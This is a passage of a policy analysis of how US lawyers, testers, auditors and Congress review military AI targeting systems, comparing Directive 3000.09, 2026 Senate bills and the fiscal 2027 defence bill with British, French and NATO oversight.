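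Old models are harder to keep. The largest language models can take up a terabyte or more, and a supplier may refuse to hand over its weights. The Pentagon could instead require the supplier to keep each version runnable in a secure facility for the retention period.

Security is a more serious objection. A complete archive would put the details that classification protects in one place, so a single theft could do great damage. The military could reduce the risk by dividing the archive among separate networks, encrypting it and requiring two officials to open a file. These measures would slow investigators down, but an hour's delay matters much less to them than to a targeting staff.

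The military also has to prevent its own people from altering the record. Software can calculate a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters it. If the command sent each hash to an inspector general on the day of the strike, an investigator could later confirm that the record was unchanged, and the inspector general would not have to hold any secrets. The check cannot show that the original record was complete or accurate.

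Automatic logging should add little delay, but people need time to write their reasons for each approval. At 20 seconds per target, 13,000 approvals would take 72 hours, or about two hours a day across all the staffs in a 38-day campaign. A first day with 1,000 targets would take five and a half hours of staff time, which is a modest amount for planned strikes. The greater danger is that officers will paste "reviewed, no concerns" into every file. Auditors could detect this by sampling the reasons and comparing them with the screen records.

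Troops under fire may not have 20 seconds, and jamming may cut their connection to the archive. Their equipment could store the log locally and send it later, and the approving officer could add his reasons within a day. For a target that planners chose weeks earlier, the software could hold back the strike order until it had saved the record.

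## Review by lawyers, testers and auditors inside government

Military lawyers, testers and senior officials can look for faults in a new system before the armed forces field it, and auditors can later check whether that scrutiny has continued. In the United States, the amount of review an AI tool gets depends largely on whether the Pentagon classes it as a weapon.

The model that mistakes water tankers for launchers could go into two products. One is a missile that circles over an area and dives at anything the model identifies as a launcher. The other is the targeting software from the earlier examples, which puts boxes on an analyst's screen. The missile would need legal review, testing and senior approval, though officials can waive the approval. The software might need only some testing and a commander who wants it, even though it could contribute to thousands of strikes and each missile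 can carry out only one.

### Legal review of new weapons

A weapons review is a legal check of a new weapon or method of warfare before a military uses it. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires one. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its armed services have carried out similar reviews under Pentagon rules since the 1970s.

Government lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. For a missile that chooses which enemy launchers to strike, the last answer depends on how often its model is wrong and in what surroundings. No rule sets a maximum error rate. A lawyer might approve the missile for open desert but reject it near a town that gets its water by lorry, because the model might mistake the lorries for launchers.

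The lawyer reviews the weapon's normal, intended use, so her approval does not make any particular strike lawful. Her approval also covers the model as it was when she read the test results. If engineers retrain the model six months later, somebody has to decide whether the change is large enough to need another review, and that person may be an engineer who does not know what the lawyer relied on.

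Military lawyers also advise commanders on individual strikes. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, whose top lawyer had already retired. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but it did not prevent him from replacing them. That September he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

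A Secretary may reasonably want advisers he trusts, and some lawyers do present a cautious policy preference as a legal requirement. There is no public evidence that the dismissals changed the legal advice on any AI system. But a colonel reviewing a weapon that the Secretary wants quickly now knows that the most senior members of her profession were dismissed, and if she decided not to write down an objection, nobody outside would know.

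### Testing before and after fielding

Developmental testers check whether a system meets its specification, while operational testers check whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. For the targeting software, those conditions would include a tired analyst and a poor connection. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on major programmes to both the Secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would reduce the director's staff from 94 to about 45, arguing that some of the work was redundant.

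Testers need about 460 detections they already know to be right or wrong to estimate a model's false-alarm rate of around 5 per cent to within two percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. Doing this separately for desert, snow, forest, towns and night would take about 2,300. If it takes five minutes to establish what each object was, one person would need almost five working weeks. A supplier who updates the model every month would have replaced it by then.

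Testers can save time by running each new version on pictures they have already labelled. They would have to hide those pictures from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model to them, and add new ones as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. This depends on the contract giving testers access to the model early enough.

According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the Pentagon's testing policies "not fully consistent" with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. GAO made 13 recommendations. GAO reviewed policies for weapons in general, so its finding does not show that testers neglected any particular AI model.

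### Senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote them in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

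These officials check that the weapon has had a legal review and realistic testing. They also check that if it can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it will stop or prompt an operator for instructions. The circling missile would therefore need a way to abort its attack if it found no launcher. Substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets can require another review.

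CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 rewrite, called the senior review "incredibly rigorous" and noted that the directive did not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The rewrite kept this approach. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, without imposing major new limits.

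Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. For other weapons, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The department must include waivers in its reports to Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent, and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

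### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

As Patel complained, Directive 3000.09 does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that commanders and operators must be able to exercise. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations to explain that the term is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. These include the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

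A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile over empty sea, but its crew can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. A missile searching for trucks near a town has more time and can do more harm by mistake, so a person would probably need to look at each truck. A single rule for both would either keep the gun from firing in time or leave the missile with too little human supervision.

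The disadvantage is that reviewers have no fixed standard for failing a weapon. If the Vice Chairman thinks a design leaves the operator too little time and an under secretary disagrees, both can cite the same words. The public usually cannot see how they settled the question.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be hard to tell apart. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical case in Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected, or whether the swarm should have gone through senior review.

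How a force operates a weapon matters as much as what the weapon can do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A commander could remove that step by changing the procedure. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but found no direct Pentagon statement confirming this.

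### Why decision-support software falls outside

The directive's definitions cover weapons, not software that recommends targets to an analyst. If a commander approves a recommended target and an aircraft bombs it, the bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because people selected its target. The directive does not require senior officials to examine how those people selected targets, even if those people accepted 1,000 recommendations in a day after a few seconds with each.

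The drafters sensibly limited the rule to weapons, since a rule that covered everything informing a strike would also cover maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. But Just Security observes that in the Iran war, AI automated or advised on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon. It also cites Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan and carry out multi-step actions, and says it is unclear where this would fit. A narrower rule could require senior approval for any software that nominates or ranks targets for attack, without covering general tools such as weather forecasts.

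Weapons review could also cover such software. Article 36 applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that this can include decision-support systems. A government might reply that software which only informs a human is not a means of warfare, which is fairly convincing for a map but much less so for a program that determines which buildings a staff looks at. An army can also have its lawyers review the software without settling whether Article 36 applies.

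The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that systems should be reliable and traceable. The principles cover all its uses of AI, so they apply to decision-support tools, but they do not require three senior officials to sign off before an army starts using a targeting model.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year afterwards. The department doesn't seem to have announced an update by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, although the department could have finished a revision without publishing it. A Senate panel approved its own rules in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

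The memorandum does not specify whether the update should make review stricter. It asks for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and elsewhere for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for evaluating national security AI.

One of its provisions requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision is aimed mainly at suppliers that restrict military use of their models, but if officials enforce it, it would also prevent a supplier from quietly replacing a version that testers had passed.

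The memorandum also rescinded its October 2024 predecessor, including the requirement for inventories of high-impact systems. A replacement governance policy, with reporting requirements, was due within 90 days. Until officials publish that policy, outsiders cannot tell whether the inventories will still be required.

In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz noted that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. Horowitz had overseen the 2023 rewrite of the directive as a Pentagon official. The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention civilians harmed in strikes, though another section requires AI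 to operate lawfully. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, was unconvinced even on privacy, and in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) it dismissed the references to constitutional rights as "lip service".

### What GAO found in October 2026

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley leads, promotes the use of AI and also oversees Responsible AI, the department's programme for making its systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, shows that one small unit, the Responsible AI Division, does both. Officials said its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to ease policy barriers. These aims conflict when a tool fails its tests, because the division then has to slow down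 a project that the rest of the office is trying to speed up.

The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The ten were to include an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO as finding that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during its restructuring.

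In 2022 the Pentagon set out 64 tasks for putting its principles into practice. By April 2026, 29 of them were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's goals of completing 56 per cent by the end of September 2024, 76 per cent by the end of September 2025 and 84 per cent by the end of September 2026. The 35 completed tasks come to about 55 per cent, one task short of the 2024 target.

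Counting tasks is a crude measure, because one task may produce a memo and another a set of testing tools. Bureaucracy Times also reports that the office had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was being put into practice, so even completing every task would not have shown that the systems worked better.

The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that during the gap, Air Force officials building their own oversight structure struggled to learn from other parts of the department. The council has since met again, but it had no charter setting how often it should meet.

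GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including every armed service except the Coast Guard, about one AI project each. The projects included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The table gives some of the answers that EconoTimes reports.

| Question about the chosen project | Answers from ten respondents |
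|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Would anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for a model like the one that confuses tankers with launchers, since its errors might appear only after it reaches a new region. But the survey ran in the summer of 2025, and ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, which officials thought was probably an undercount. A project may also have had suitable safety requirements under another name. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

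The department can agree to a recommendation and still take years to act on it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended guidance on which parts of the department are responsible for what when they collaborate on AI. The department agreed, and in August 2026 officials said they expected to finish by April 2027, five years after the recommendation. The department had already carried out the other six recommendations. In a separate review, GAO asked the department for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. Without such a definition, it is hard to count the department's qualified reviewers.

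### What auditors can see

GAO staff can hold security clearances and sometimes see much more than the public does. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Pentagon, which does not have to publish an inventory of them. They chose four to study closely and read the contracts. They found that the department did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms secured data rights or adequate testing. An office could therefore sign a contract that gave testers no access to a model's training data, even though another office had already found the same gap in its own contract.

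The Pentagon's inspector general can audit AI programmes as well as investigate complaints. In 2020 the office reported that several parts of the department and some contractors had not consistently protected their AI data and technology. But the law lets the Secretary stop an audit that would require access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters if he decides that national security requires stopping it. This power could apply to audits of targeting models, since many questions about them would involve operational plans. The Secretary must explain any decision to stop an audit to Congress.

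Neither GAO nor the inspector general can order a commander to stop using a system. They usually examine programmes and procedures, so even a good audit may not reveal that a particular model performs poorly on tankers.

### Review in the United Kingdom, France and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules on "dependable AI", in November 2024. The rules cover AI throughout the ministry, including decision-support software, so they avoid the gap left by Directive 3000.09. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. British officials can therefore stop a targeting tool even if it isn't classed as a weapon, but they work for the ministry that wants to use it.

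The ministry also has an AI ethics advisory panel made up of defence officials, academics and people from industry and civil society. A senior ministry official has chaired it. The panel advises mainly on policy and has no power to block a project. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee called for the panel to have a wider remit and for the ministry to publish the panel's agendas and minutes.

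France created a defence ethics committee in 2020, with 18 civilian and military members from fields such as law, medicine, philosophy and engineering. It advises the armed forces minister and has published opinions on classes of technology. In 2021 it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command, but accepted weapons with partial autonomy under certain conditions. The minister had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons in 2019, so the opinion doesn't show whether the committee would oppose a project that a minister wanted.

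NATO's Data and AI Review Board, made up of representatives of the member states, began work in 2023. Its first main task was to develop a certification standard to help governments and companies check systems against NATO's principles for responsible AI. The board depends on what allies choose to share and cannot veto their projects. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed.

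### Reviewers who share a boss with the programme

Most American reviewers report, directly or through several superiors, to the Secretary who has demanded rapid adoption of AI. The next table compares them with GAO and the European bodies.

| Reviewer | Who chooses the head or members | What they can usually see | Power over a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services' top lawyers | The President, with Senate consent | Classified designs and test results | A weapon needs a legal review, but other software may not |
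| Operational test director | The President, with Senate consent | Test data from major programmes | Full production of a major weapon must wait for the director's report |
| Responsible AI Division | Pentagon management | What project offices share | Advises |
| Pentagon inspector general | The President, with Senate consent | Most records, unless the Secretary stops an audit | Recommends |
| GAO | The President, with Senate consent, for a 15-year term | Many classified records | Recommends and reports to Congress |
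| British ethics panel | The defence ministry | Ministry briefings | Advises |
| French ethics committee | The armed forces minister | Evidence from officials and experts | Advises |
| NATO review board | Member governments | What allies share | Advises |

The Secretary can weaken a review without telling the reviewer what to conclude, by replacing the top lawyers, halving the testing staff or leaving posts empty. Some of the damage may be unintentional. Officials told GAO that the council had stopped meeting because people were busy, and overworked staff can miss a fault as easily as staff who are afraid to report one.

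Defenders of internal review reply that only insiders have the access and expertise to do it, and they are largely right. A philosophy professor on an ethics panel cannot test a model on classified images, and someone who has never worked in a targeting cell may not realise that analysts stop reading a warning they have seen many times. Insiders can also raise a problem while it is still cheap to fix.

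But GAO's survey shows that insiders often lack access too. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent about their data or algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny. Auditors can also have clearance and still be independent. GAO's auditors could read a classified list without working for the Secretary, and only Congress can remove GAO's head early.

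A government could protect internal reviewers in a similar way without taking the final decision away from its leaders. The top lawyers and the test director could serve fixed terms, and the President could be required to explain any early removal publicly to Congress. Contracts could guarantee testers a copy of each model version. If the test director objected to a targeting model, the force could not field it until the Deputy Secretary overruled the objection in writing. In an emergency he could do that within an hour, and an investigator later examining a strike on a water tanker would know that he had been warned.

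## What legislatures can see and require

A test director's objection to a targeting model matters more if someone who does not work for the Secretary can read it and act on it. Members of Congress can do both. They fund the armed forces and can ban a use of AI, attach conditions to its funding or make officials testify about it. But they first have to find out what the forces are doing, and most of what they learn comes from the Pentagon.

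### What House leaders knew about AI in Iran

In March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress did not know enough to tell whether a person approved every strike. "My plate is full already," he told NOTUS (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). "I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information and he would press for classified briefings.

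Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, told NOTUS that there was "never a situation where a human's not in the loop". He may have been right about Iran, but Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop. So his confidence presumably came from what officials had told him about their practice, and his chairman had not seen enough to confirm it.

Rogers had a reasonable excuse, since his committee oversees ships, bases, pay and a budget of more than a trillion dollars, and no chairman can follow every piece of software. But someone in Congress has to follow this one, and no law specified what to check. That same week, Senator Kelly told defence officials at a hearing that Congress had not yet set "any kind of clear statutory framework" for AI in lethal operations.

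### Hearings and closed briefings

At a public hearing, each member usually gets five minutes for questions and answers together. The House committee has nearly 60 members, so a full round takes almost five hours. An official can use up most of a member's turn by talking for four minutes, or decline to answer in public because the information is classified.

Hearings work best for arguments that do not depend on secrets. At the September 2026 hearing, witnesses could explain why human approval may not amount to control when software proposes targets very quickly. But to show that approval was inadequate in Iran, a member would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, which the Pentagon has not published.

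Members can also learn more by asking specific questions. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for them to put to defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. An official can answer yes to "Is a human always in the loop?" without committing to much. It would be harder to give a reassuring answer to "How many of the targets that Maven recommended on the first day did reviewers reject, and what was the median review time?" If the official replies that the figures are classified, the member has at least learned that they exist and can ask for them in a closed session.

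Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, but their aides do. Committee staff can usually get the highest clearances, though in the House, aides in a member's own office have generally been unable to see the most sensitive intelligence. A member may therefore attend a technical briefing without the aide who would notice a weak answer. If a briefer says that a model classifies 98 per cent of vehicles correctly, the member has to know that most of its launcher detections could still be wrong when launchers are rare, and ask about them specifically. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to help with such questions, but closed it in 1995. GAO has since built up a technology team that does part of the same work.

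Even fewer members receive briefings on the most secret programmes. The Pentagon normally reports special access programmes to the defence committees, but the Secretary can waive this requirement for some programmes and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. If a targeting model belonged to one of these waived programmes, only Rogers and Smith on their committee would know about it.

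A member who learns something troubling in a closed briefing usually cannot repeat it publicly. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not tell the public that the answer was false. The public learned of the collection three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

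The Constitution would have protected Wyden from prosecution if he had revealed the programme in a Senate debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record and was not prosecuted. But a chamber can discipline its own members, and officials may stop confiding in a committee that leaks, so most members keep quiet. A closed briefing can therefore leave an objector worse off, because she can no longer speculate in public about something she now knows.

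### Letters, and who may talk to Congress

Members of Congress also wrote to the Pentagon about the strike on the school in Minab, but almost eight months later they were still waiting for the findings. Members cannot compel an answer by letter, and although a committee can issue a subpoena, the majority party controls that power. In 2026 the President's party controlled both chambers.

Congressional staff often learn more from a telephone call to a programme manager than from a formal reply. On 15 October 2025 Hegseth and Feinberg made such calls harder with a memo requiring almost everyone in the department, including senior commanders and the services' leaders, to go through its central legislative affairs office before communicating officially with Congress. Until then the services and many agencies had managed their own contacts. The memo warned that unauthorised contacts, however well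 meant, could undermine the department's priorities in Congress.

The rule has a respectable purpose. Armed services have long lobbied sympathetic members to save projects that the Secretary wanted to cancel, and civilian control suffers when they succeed. A central office can also stop two officials from giving a committee different figures. But different figures sometimes alert a committee to a problem. If the programme office says that a model's false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, and a colonel in the field says that his staff is seeing 20 per cent, an aide who hears both will ask why they differ. An office that clears a single answer beforehand will probably remove the discrepancy, even if nobody there intends to hide anything.

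The memo did not remove service members' statutory right to write to members of Congress as individuals. An analyst could still lawfully write to her senator about the water tankers. But she may not know this, and an aide who receives her letter will find it harder to check the story informally with the analyst's colleagues.

### Reports that the Pentagon writes about itself

Congress can order the department to report on almost anything. GAO counted 513 such requirements in 2000 and 1,429 in 2020. Members keep adding more, partly because both parties can easily agree on a briefing or report. In one batch of amendments to the fiscal 2027 bill, the House Armed Services Committee ordered a briefing on adopting AI tools for aircrew. Another amendment in the batch would authorise a pilot programme to test technology for proving which human authorised a consequential action. Such proof could help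 an investigator more than most reports would.

In the defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress also required the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons. Without this requirement, officials could routinely use the exception for urgent military need, and Congress might never know. But the requirement doesn't let Congress block a waiver. And because the directive covers weapons, the Pentagon needs no waiver to field software that recommends targets, such as Maven, so the reports would not cover it.

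In each of these reports, the department describes its own conduct. Officials can now draft them with the Pentagon's chatbots, which are suited to this kind of paperwork. This could help, since many reports arrive late and staff who spend less time writing could spend more time checking facts. But a chatbot that summarises 40 incident files may leave out the three that matter, and the official who signs the summary may have read as little of the files as the committee has. Congress would then be relying on an opaque chatbot to learn about military AI systems that are also opaque.

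A committee could reduce this risk by requiring a named official to vouch for each figure and attach the data behind it. Committee staff could use AI too, for example to list every number that the Pentagon has changed or dropped since last year's report, but they would still have to ask the Pentagon why it made those changes.

### Withholding money

Congress can refuse to fund a system, or hold back part of a budget until officials comply with a demand. The fiscal 2026 law withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees the unedited video of American strikes on alleged drug boats. Members could use the same method to get the Minab findings or Maven's error rates.

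Withholding the travel budget was a clever choice because it put no troops at risk. If Congress held back money for Maven during a war, commanders could say that members were taking away a tool troops relied on, and they might be right. A threat to cut a system's funding is more credible before the system is widely used. So many people now use Maven that Congress can probably no longer credibly threaten to cancel it, although it could still refuse to pay for an expansion.

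### Six Senate bills

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by writing rules in advance, and they have begun to do so for AI. LawAI, a legal research group, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defence law. Many are meant to speed up adoption. Others require the department to create a standard framework for assessing the models it already uses and a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, but neither requirement limits what a commander may do with a model.

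In May and June 2026 senators introduced six bills that went further. The table relies on the section-by-section comparison in Just Security.

| Bill and sponsors | What it would require or forbid | Records and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | Certification and testing of AI-enabled autonomous weapons; sorting of systems by how much human judgement they need | Exempts some systems that the Secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress, once notified, does not object |
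| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with a realistic civilian presence; a way for operators to shut the system down | A store of incident and failure reports |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, on certain AI surveillance and targeting of people in the United States, and on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement | The Secretary could waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people |
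| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Testing throughout a system's life; extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Documentation and audits for high-consequence uses; officials could delay some notices to Congress for security reasons |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Weapons that commanders and operators understand and control; training in working with machines; a permanent civilian-harm policy office | Retention of records about targeting decisions |
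| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military personnel | Sets no limits on weapons |

Tom Cotton is the only Republican among these sponsors, and his bill with Kelly would mainly commission research on whether people will keep the skills to catch a machine's mistakes. It may still be one of the more useful proposals, because the other bills rely on people having those skills.

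The bills would have had different effects on the cases described earlier. Kelly's rule on records might have let Central Command find out whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, instead of telling reporters that it had "no way of knowing". Gillibrand's extra review would help if a model marked a water tanker as a launcher with a score of 0.62, barely above the threshold, but not if the score were 0.97, since a model can give a wrong identification a high score.

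Naming a commander, as Schiff proposes, would make it easier to hold someone accountable for a strike. The phrase "class of engagements" could weaken this, because one general might be accountable for thousands of strikes he never looked at. The exemption in the Coons and Reed bill is also weak, because it would treat Congress's silence as consent even though Congress is silent on most matters.

Slotkin's waiver contains the most concrete test in any of the bills, a comparison of the weapon's performance with that of humans. A weapon built on the early version of Maven would have failed, because that version identified fewer tanks in tests than human analysts did. The test would be easier to pass if officials could choose the conditions. A model might beat tired analysts in the desert but do far worse than them in snow, so the comparison would have to use conditions from the places where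 the force plans to fight.

None of the bills fully defines how much control a human must have. Just Security asks how much time, information and independence an operator needs before her involvement counts as a safeguard. It also points out that the bills focus on the final decision to use force, although AI may shape a target file weeks earlier. None of the bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before deployment or a review after a strike to which AI contributed, and none limits the pace of a campaign. By Airwars' count, American and Israeli forces together struck about 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days. At that pace, reviewers could have had too little time to examine each strike even if every one had an accountable commander and a trained operator.

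Another bipartisan bill followed in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that the bill would order new reporting requirements for the commercial frontier models the Pentagon already uses and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. It addresses a part of the problem that weapons rules miss, since a general-purpose chatbot can end up in a targeting workflow even if no one bought it as a weapon.

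### From the bills to the defence act

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so their sponsors try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. For instance, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Kelly had added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

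The Senate committee's version drew on most or all of the six bills. Its section 1647 covered autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility", defined as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", to ensure that it complied with the law, and to understand the operational context. Officials would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own required level of human judgement. The section also provided for reviews before development and before fielding, tests in realistic conditions, and a repository of failure reports. Elsewhere the bill required training in how to question and override an AI's output, and section 1653 called for regulations to keep a clear and accountable human chain of command.

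The Senate version also adopted Slotkin's three bans but dropped her waiver. Just Security considers this version stronger. It is stricter on paper, but without a waiver the ban on lethal autonomous weapons may leave less evidence behind. The ban applies only where there is no "appropriate" human judgement, and nobody has defined "appropriate". A Secretary who decided that switching on a drone swarm was enough judgement would not need a waiver. Under Slotkin's original bill, he might have sought one to be safe, and would then have had to show that the swarm made no more errors than people do.

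The House version set fewer rules of its own. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. That wording would bring Maven under the directive and subject targeting software to the senior review it now escapes. The update would have to address human responsibility, audit trails, testing and training, but the Pentagon would decide what to require on each, so it could comply with brief, general language if it wanted to move fast.

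Both versions also promoted the technology they regulated. The Senate Armed Services Committee listed permission to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems among its bill's achievements. Its summary also includes a change that could help testers. Contractors would have to justify any restrictions they place on technical data, instead of the government having to prove that it needs the data.

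### The compromise text of December 2026

AI had little to do with whether the bill passed. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the Iran war. According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, the House approved its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, splitting mostly along party lines, also over the war. The procedural rule for that vote also tied the bill to an unrelated measure on voter identification. A member who wanted the AI provisions but opposed the war could not vote on them separately.

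Leaders of the two committees then negotiated a single text. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged them in October to include robust limits. The leaders released the result on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described it as a product of the House's bill and the version that the Senate committee had approved in June, so the full Senate had not voted on the Senate version's AI rules before the negotiations.

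The outcome is unconfirmed for the main AI rules, which are the Senate's three bans and its definition of human responsibility, and the House's extension of Directive 3000.09 to targeting software. These rules show what one committee and one chamber wanted, but they cannot yet be treated as binding on the Pentagon. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does include some smaller provisions. It has sections on the deputy directors of operational testing and the availability of that office's annual reports, on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and on a pilot programme to secure the data used by AI systems.

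The compromise US defence bill authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). As of 9 December, it still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature to become law.

Members usually have only days to study such a text before they vote. The previous year's act ran to more than 3,000 pages, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Few members can have read all of it, and at this stage they normally vote on the whole bill and cannot amend individual sections. The public can compare the three versions afterwards and see what the negotiators removed, but often cannot tell who asked for the removals.

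### Whether statutes would age too fast

Opponents of detailed legislation argue that AI changes faster than Congress can write laws. The President signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, the same month the Pentagon opened its chatbot portal. By the time negotiators released the next year's text, the portal was also running agents, so rules that suited the software of December 2025 might already have been out of date.

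Compulsory reviews also take time. If a supplier updates a model every month and each version needs a six-week review, troops will always be at least one version behind. In wartime that can lead to deaths, for example if the new version finds launchers that the old one misses. An enemy's legislature may not impose this delay.

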